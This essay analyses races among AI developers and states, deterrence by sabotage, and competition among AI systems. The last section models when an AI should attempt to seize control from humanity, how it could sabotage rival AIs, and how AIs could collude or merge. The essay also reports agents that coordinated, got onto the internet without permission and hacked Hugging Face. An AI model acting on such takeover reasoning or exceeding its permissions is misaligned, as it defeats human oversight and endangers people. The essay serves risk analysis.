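The 18 months in the second row is an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of the prize so that three companies would race at that pace. The model therefore can't show that they really would. The comparisons between rows are more informative, but they depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The model also gives each added company its own compute, so it leaves out the delay from dividing a fixed stock of hardware.

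A company that slows down alone achieves rather little. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

Openness is much better at slowing developers in the model. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Burtsev's model, by contrast, exchange between developers sped up progress because each could build on the others' work. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is stronger. Gan also notes that, in practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals.

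### The case for racing between states

Supporters of racing say that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best people at all mental work, could dominate everyone else. They argue that if a rival state is going to build it anyway, holding back means losing. They add that developing AI sooner brings cures and growth sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work.

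Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a table of payoffs to one state, in which only the order of the numbers matters, and then revise it twice.

| Version | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

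The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, although both states would prefer that neither raced. The first revision lowers the payoff when both race, because haste leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and raises the risk of war. The second lowers the payoff for a state that races alone, because it might not get far enough ahead to dominate.

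In the last row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means better whatever the rival does. A state with any doubt about its rival would still race. But if cooperation were worth even slightly more than 3, each state would hold back when it was confident that the other would too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do expect cooperation to bring additional benefits.

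Their better argument is that one state's choice affects its rival's. Racing can persuade a rival that it has to race too, so believing that a race is inevitable may help cause it. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they saw few signs of a real race between states. Governments were investing relatively little in leading AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download.

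American leaders have since talked more like competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they think China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. It might then lose that race, end up in a nuclear war, or win and build a superintelligence that nobody controls.

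### When a mutual pause would be stable

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophic loss of control must be before self-interested states would both pause. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A state that pauses can still win, but less often against a rival that races. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1.

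Four outcomes are possible, depending on these values and on the gap between the states. If the states expect a catastrophe to do little harm, both race. If they expect it to do great harm, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, there may be a problem of trust, in which each would pause if it expected the other to, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

When both states are equally capable, a mutual pause is stable if

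C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ½ − 1

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and σ measures uncertainty. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *C* must be at least 1.6, so losing control must be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces that to 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. These are low bars for anyone who thinks a loss of control could mean human extinction.

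Agreement is harder when one state is ahead. If the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the ½ becomes 0.88 for the laggard, and *C* has to reach about 3.6 before the laggard will pause. The frontrunner would pause however mild or severe a catastrophe would be, because it expects to win anyway.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures how hard it is to predict which of the two states will win. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one state always wins. A higher σ makes a pause easier because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when luck matters more. It is less clear whether doubts about feasibility would have the same effect.

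In the model, a mutual pause could be stable, but states would not necessarily reach one. At equal capability, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a mutual race is also stable unless *C* is above about 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, what each state does depends on what it expects the other to do.

### What rivals can see of each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment and react to each other. Speeds range from 0 for a pause to 1 for a race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does.

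If both developers race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is below this value, they race, and no equilibrium keeps both at the safe pace. When the rate is above (1 − *g*)α, an unrestrained race is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two values, racing and keeping the safe pace are both possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

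In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own, because its rival may carry on. The threat of a permanent race keeps both at the safe pace, since if either one speeds up, both will race from then on. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain.

The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company sees the other's new models only after a fixed delay. A company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead afterwards. In the middle range, pacing can therefore continue only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and the discount rate in the paper's examples, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about three times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.7.

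This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. A company that can't respond to what it learns can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much risk to take. If it can respond, it can use the same knowledge to match its rival's restraint and punish cheating. Developers train new AI models every few months and can change plans in between, so the model with repeated choices is closer to their situation. It suggests that the leading companies' strong unreleased AI models make restraint harder to sustain, and that outside evaluators with access to those systems, such as METR, could help.

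Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out the research loop, in which more capable AI speeds up further progress. In reality, a developer that cheated could use its hidden AI to build the next one, so its lead would grow faster and cheating would be more tempting. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden AI is harmless until its owner deploys it. If it could cause a disaster earlier, cheating would be less attractive.

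### Pausing while compute keeps growing

A leader that wants to stay ahead can't pause alone for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower at first gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and that help fades as the gap closes.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months in the model. A follower that secretly restarts after a year would reach the leader's level in 8.6 months, and after two years it would need only 5.7 months. A longer pause therefore leaves its rival less time to find out and respond, so both countries need more monitoring to discourage cheating. Each will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement.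 In Gan's main example, the cost of the monitoring needed reaches that limit after almost 19 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
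| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

These dates are sensitive to the invented values they rest on for what each country gains and loses. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds only from about the sixth month to the tenth. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust. The shrinkage depends entirely on growth in compute, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of usable chips would stop it, although it would need more inspection and place a greater burden on ordinary customers. Without a measure like this, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040 looks hard to sustain.

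Growing compute also shortens the period after a pause. By Gan's equations, a developer that stops for a year at the Automated Coder and then resumes at full speed needs 11.2 more months instead of 18. After a two-year pause, it needs 6.5. The two-year pause therefore delays the end of the period by little more than a year, and compresses the remaining progress into about a third of the time. Such a pause would not be worthwhile if people only waited during it.

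The developer could use the extra hardware for safety instead. Gan calculates that after a year's delay, it could follow the original 18-month path at the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving much more for safety research. But how much such research would improve safety is unknown. For the developer to keep risk below roughly 1 percent a month and finish no more than a year late, safety research would have to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's scenario assumes.

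### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic's policy changed in the direction these models predict for a company that restrains itself alone. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision nine months later when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

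In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A company might publicly support a slowdown because it would slow down only if its rivals did, or because it wanted to race while looking responsible, so these statements are weak evidence of which game the developers think they are playing.

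The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one agreement the developers have signed, does not limit how fast they develop AI. The September 29 accord commits the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and sets no penalties. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race. If audits led every company to raise the share of compute it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies would also put more compute into capability research.

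Other proposals do address speed. The AI Futures Project has listed four options, which Gan sets out:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old for their research;
- a limit on the risk each company may impose, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

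On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The plan resembles the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability advances only as fast as safety allows. The plan depends on a shared measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

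Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a developer could stay under the limit while its models became far more capable. Rivals would notice the advance too late, which would undermine restraint as a hidden model would. Still, this disagreement is about how to measure capability, which is easier to settle than whether to limit it.

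Britain has proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it plans to pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). None of these measures would limit the pace of AI development, but disclosure and independent checks could help rivals see what the others are doing, which they would need before they could trust such a limit.

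Any limit also faces objections that the models mostly leave out. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms.

### When rivalry shortens the intermediate period

Competition shortens the period of merely good AI if arriving first is worth a lot, developers can hide their progress, and none of them can hold the others to a limit. Most of these conditions apply in late 2026. Based on public evidence, the leading American companies are at most a few months apart. They also have stronger models that they haven't released, and no agreement among them limits how fast they move. On balance, competition is probably making the period shorter than it would be with a single cautious developer.

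That comparison assumes that the single developer is cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist whose profit also grew at rate α would race whenever the rate of disaster was below (1 − g)α. Two rivals can sustain the safe pace at rates as low as (1 − g)(α − β). They have less to gain from racing because each one's progress reduces the other's profit. At disaster rates between these two thresholds, a monopolist would race but two rivals could agree not to, so competition could lengthen the intermediate period. That would require the rivals to be able to watch each other and to expect each other to keep to the agreement.

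Developers' beliefs about how dangerous AI is may matter more than the number of developers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, Gan's three companies would put at least half their compute into research even if speed won them no prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Developers who share that view would have little reason to slow down, with or without rivals, unless they also counted the harm to everyone else.

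## Sabotage and deterrence between rivals

A state that can't persuade a rival to slow down may try to slow it by force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The paper predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival's AI project if they see that the rival is about to turn superintelligence into dominance. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

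### Why states might attack AI projects

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the first state to fully automate AI research could speed up its progress enough to turn a lead of months into a much larger one. That state might then develop weapons that neutralized its rivals' nuclear forces. A promise to use AI peacefully wouldn't reassure the rivals, because nothing could hold the state to it once it was dominant. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

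Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in his review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of surviving warheads could still deter the AI's owner. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing that it would probably win.

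In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, a state worried about a rival's AI progress escalates in steps. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

The nuclear analogy is looser than the name MAIM suggests. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these don't matter, because a saboteur acts before its rival has a superintelligence and so doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. They compare this to American efforts to stop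 Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the less encouraging precedent of North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb.

The reply doesn't address the other requirements for a credible threat. A state must still be able to see the rival project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, act in time and do lasting damage.

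### Seeing the project

The largest AI data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, developers can't easily put them underground. A rival can therefore find them. But a software-driven explosion needs no new buildings or chips. The developer only has to switch some of its hardware from serving customers to running AI researchers, which would look much the same from outside.

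Chan and colleagues warn that a developer could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing, because it uses its newest systems internally first. Acceleration is hard to measure even when the developer cooperates, and METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from incomplete, stolen information, and its government might have to decide whether to attack based on that judgement.

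Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that states would misjudge each other. He thinks states could watch chips and data centres closely and still miss an important new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A false alarm could be just as dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

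Spies inside the companies could see much more. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI developers is remarkably lax, and Delaney expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. Arnold thinks the United States would find it harder to infiltrate Chinese developers, although it can study the models they release openly. Each side would also have reason to spread false information to make its own AI look less advanced.

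A state with good sources inside the developer would probably notice a software explosion, but a state without them could easily miss it. Deterrence therefore depends on developers having poor security, which they have strong reasons to improve as their models become more valuable. Delaney accepts that anyone who wants this kind of deterrence to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security.

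### Recognising the point of no return

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. But developers approach this line gradually, through steps that are each too small to justify an attack but together lead to what the rival fears. David Abecassis calls this "salami slicing" in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). The paper also points out that a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training it. A red line drawn early enough to be safe might therefore rule out many ordinary products.

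By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that AI leads rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, with no obvious point for a rival to intervene.

Full automation may also be the wrong trigger for an attack. If r is 1.39, progress would already be accelerating while people still did a quarter of the work. An attack when r is below 1 would risk war over a project that was going to slow down anyway. A rival would need to know r to tell these cases apart, and even the developers don't know it.

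Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that the uncertainty still restrains it.

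Ambiguity probably discourages some risk-taking. But shutting down a power grid is a single hostile act, while developers make AI a little more useful to researchers every month for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer might not realise it was provoking a rival until the first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, suggesting that early, limited sabotage could itself show a rival what won't be tolerated. That works only if the rival interprets the sabotage correctly and doesn't retaliate more severely.

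*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, also questions the common assumption that great powers will be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

### Time to respond

A faster takeoff gives rivals less warning. Abecassis thinks automated research could plausibly go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between full automation and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to intervene.

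The evidence on training times counts against the most extreme scenarios, since retraining alone would probably stretch a software explosion to most of a year or longer. But a state would use up much of that time noticing the change, convincing its leaders, choosing a response and perhaps issuing a warning before it acted.

Suppose a developer is on the accelerating 17-month path from the growth model. A rival notices after three doublings, when the software is eight times as efficient as at the start, and needs six months to respond. By then the software is nearly 200 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 20 times if progress had stayed at the original pace. Because of the acceleration, the rival has to stop a system whose software is about ten times as efficient, and which may be much better at detecting and resisting sabotage.

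A very slow takeoff would give rivals plenty of warning but could remove their reason to attack. If they stay close behind throughout, no state gains a decisive advantage and none needs to strike. Delaney concludes that deterrence by sabotage suits a takeoff of months to years, slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them.

A long period of intermediate AI before the takeoff would give states time to agree on red lines, build tools for inspecting data centres and learn how the other side reacts. It would also give them time to prepare attacks and defences. These preparations could make an early strike more tempting, because a state that expected its rival's defences to improve might attack while it still could. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum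 count preventive war among the main catastrophic risks of racing, and think it especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals.

### Damage that lasts

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a project for long enough to matter, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. He also notes that Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and the players may have been wrong about what real attacks could do.

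Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that recovery would be hard because the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

In the growth model, a loss of hardware slows the research loop without changing whether it accelerates. With λ at 0.7, a developer that lost nine tenths of its compute would take about five times as long to reach each later level of software quality, but only until it replaced the hardware. The developer would also keep its methods and any models it had copied elsewhere. Sabotage could therefore delay an explosion, perhaps considerably, but would not rule it out.

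Mowshowitz asks what a few months of delay would achieve. Among close rivals, it could change who leads. If the leader is four months ahead of the saboteur and sabotage delays it by six, the saboteur ends up two months ahead. That makes the attack more useful to a state that wants to win the race and harder to present as self-defence. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China offered to hold back too.

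### Would the threat deter anyone?

A state can deter a rival by denial, which means convincing it that an attempt will fail, or by punishment, which means making it suffer for trying. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial. Hendrycks and Khoja quote critics at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, who see a basic weakness in this approach because a state that gives up its project out of fear loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

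Suppose sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a state gains *G* if its project survives and loses *C* if it fails. On average, the attempt is worthwhile unless 0.9 × *C* is greater than 0.1 × *G*, so to deter the state, the loss from failure has to be more than a ninth of the gain from success. If success means lasting dominance over every other state, losing some data centres may well be too small a loss to deter it. States are often more cautious than such averages imply, as Abecassis notes, but fear of a rival's success can also make them accept unusual risks.

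The threatening state could raise *C* by promising wider punishment, but that would make a general war more likely. It may also be reluctant to carry out even a limited attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence rather than attack.

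Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to defences, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. They add that many of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. This is a fair point about the risk of war, but it is less convincing as a defence of the recommendation to prepare for sabotage, because those preparations could make an attack easier to order.

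Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

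Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which is the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney presents it as the chance of the slowdown alone, but his second step already includes the delay, so by his own definitions that chance is 42 percent. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that even an attack that works as intended would carry a substantial risk of a much larger conflict.

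### Stealing a model instead of stopping it

Stealing AI models is a milder way for a state to protect itself than attacking a rival. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China could copy the best American models, it could stay competitive even if its own developers fell behind, and would have less reason to attack. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* beneath their essay goes further and describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap between states.

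Sabotage slows the leader's research, while theft leaves it running and speeds up the thief's. Theft may bring superintelligence closer, since a second developer can now run a strong research loop. It does not reduce the danger that somebody loses control of an AI, and if anything increases it by giving another developer a powerful model that it may not know how to control.

Theft also works less well as progress speeds up, because stolen models go out of date sooner. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models. A state that relied on theft during the intermediate period could have only riskier options left a few months into an explosion.

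Improving the security of AI models could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Models still need protection, since criminals could steal them too, but the risk of war is a reason to offer rivals some other form of reassurance as security improves.

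Arnold points out that spying to monitor a project is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal from it, because both require access to the developer's secrets. A developer that discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to monitor the project, steal from it or prepare an attack.

### Making a first strike less likely

Critics of mutual sabotage have proposed several alternatives. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Rivals could then detect violations more easily and would have longer to respond, but the world would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

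Researchers at RAND would rather make attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

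Hendrycks and Khoja recommend nearly the opposite, warning against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Both positions are reasonable. A state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic, and its rival has less to gain by striking first. But the same defences would protect a bid for dominance, and a rival that could no longer stop such a bid with limited sabotage might turn to more drastic measures. Resilience is therefore safer if states are confident that nobody is seeking dominance.

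Confidence of that kind is what Chan and colleagues hope to build. They warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. To reduce the danger, they suggest that states:

- share information about AI incidents and agree to report early warning signs;
- negotiate limits on destabilising AI, and pay for research on how to verify them;
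- make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research;
- run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

Sharing information about incidents could prevent a particularly dangerous misunderstanding, in which one country mistakes a rival's accident for sabotage. In 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to complete cyber security tests separately, began to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had hacked into a Chinese developer instead, China could easily have taken the accident for American sabotage. A prompt and believable explanation might have prevented retaliation, but only if the two governments already had a way to communicate.

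Chan and colleagues also want developers to report to their own governments how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. To tell an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress, a rival would need these facts most. However, a government might keep them secret, especially if its own developers were pulling ahead.

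## Competition among the AI systems themselves

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems may become rivals alongside companies and states. If they come to pursue aims of their own, they may compete with each other as well as with people, and an AI's most dangerous rival could be its own next version. Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI can act as if it had goals and fears whether or not it really has them. Nobody has yet observed AIs of human ability competing over long-term aims, so most claims about such competition rest on argument.

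### Bids for power that come too early

An AI that wanted to take control of the world would usually gain by waiting. It could collect resources, learn from experience and act only when it was almost sure to win. But waiting also gives other AIs time to appear. If their aims conflict with its own, it may do better to act before it is ready.

In a simple model of this choice, an AI has to defeat humanity and then every other AI. Its chance of defeating humanity is *P*, and there are *N* AIs, including itself. If each AI is equally likely to win the contest among them, the AI's chance of winning both contests is *P*/*N*. The table starts with *P* at 1 percent and *N* at 1, and shows the overall chance for an AI that improves faster than its rivals multiply and for one that improves more slowly.

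| Years of waiting | *P* doubles each year, *N* grows by half | *P* grows by half each year, *N* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

The fast improver should wait about six and a half years, until *P* reaches 100 percent. Its overall chance of success is then nearly 7 percent, and waiting longer only adds rivals. The slow improver should act at once, even though it will almost certainly fail, because its chances never get better. This holds whether it starts at 1 percent or 0.001 percent. In this model, the AIs that improve slowly are the most likely to attack early.

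Quick plans also do better than reliable ones in the model. If the fast improver had a plan that could give it a 50 percent chance against humanity after three years, there would be only about three and a half AIs by then, including itself, and its overall chance would be 15 percent. An AI might also try to delay its rivals. Suppose the slow improver spends three years on sabotage that halves its own chance but cuts the growth in the number of AIs to 20 percent a year. Its overall chance eventually reaches about 2 percent, twice what it would get by acting immediately. If the sabotage took six years, its chance would never get back to 1 percent.

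The argument makes the strong assumption that the AIs want incompatible things, and want them without limit. It also assumes that anything short of total victory is worthless to them. If partial success had value, an AI that could get even 2 percent of what it wanted by continuing to work for people would have no reason to gamble on a 1 percent chance of getting everything. We also do not know whether the number of capable AIs will grow faster than any one of them can improve. If building one takes an enormous data centre, each may have few rivals.

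If the premises hold, slow progress would bring a series of failed bids for power, which people would probably notice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists accidents and public backlash among the possible causes of a deliberate slowdown, so early bids could lengthen the period of intermediate AI. In a very fast takeoff, the leading AI might have no comparable rivals, and people would get no warning from failed bids.

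### Bargaining and merging

Two AIs that both expect to be overtaken could agree to wait and grow stronger together, but each might gain by betraying the other first. The table shows one AI's chance of final victory, in percent, under some invented values.

| This AI's choice | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 10 |
| Strike | 51 | 20 |

Each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and each ends up with a 20 percent chance instead of 50. If a surprise attack gave a 49 percent chance instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other would both wait, because waiting together gives each of them 50 percent.

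The AIs could also divide what they would otherwise fight over. If fighting would destroy a fifth of it, two equally strong AIs would each expect to get 40 percent of the original total by fighting, so both would gain from any division that gave each more than that. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when such bargains exist. Two of his main answers were that states hide information about their strength and can't commit to keeping an agreement.

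AIs may be better than states at solving both problems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code. A program that can check how another will respond can cooperate where people would find it too risky. Salib mentions the same possibility but adds that the AIs would have to understand the relevant code. This is a serious obstacle today because a trained model's aims are spread over billions of numbers that are very hard to interpret.

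An intelligence explosion also makes promises harder to keep. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful now, but one will have 90 percent of their combined power in a year. That AI can promise to keep sharing equally, but it will soon be able to demand 90 percent. The other AI may prefer to fight now, while it can still expect to get 40 percent.

A merger would avoid this problem. The two AIs could build a single successor that pursued an agreed mixture of their aims, then shut themselves down so that neither could break the deal. Many AIs could merge into one this way without a war. But to trust the merger, they would have to know how to give a more capable AI exactly the aims they had chosen.

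### Why an AI might not build its successor

It is usual to assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, gives the standard reason, which is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib thinks the standard case for fearing AI points the other way. That case has three premises:

- a very capable AI could have almost any goal;
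- almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources;
- nobody knows how to make sure that it has the right goal.

If these are good reasons for people to fear a more capable AI, they are also good reasons for an AI to fear its successor.

An AI does seem to have one advantage over people, since it could copy the objective its developers used in training. Salib replies that training often produces aims that differ from the objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A successor trained on the same objective could learn a different aim from its predecessor's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a person building an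 AI and an AI building a more intelligent successor as two versions of the same problem.

Salib argues that changing itself would be no safer for the AI than building a separate successor, because if its goals shifted along the way, the new version would want to keep the new goals and would not change back. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives this worry some theoretical support. According to the paper, an agent that is imperfect at choosing the best action can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself, whereas one that only lacks information does not.

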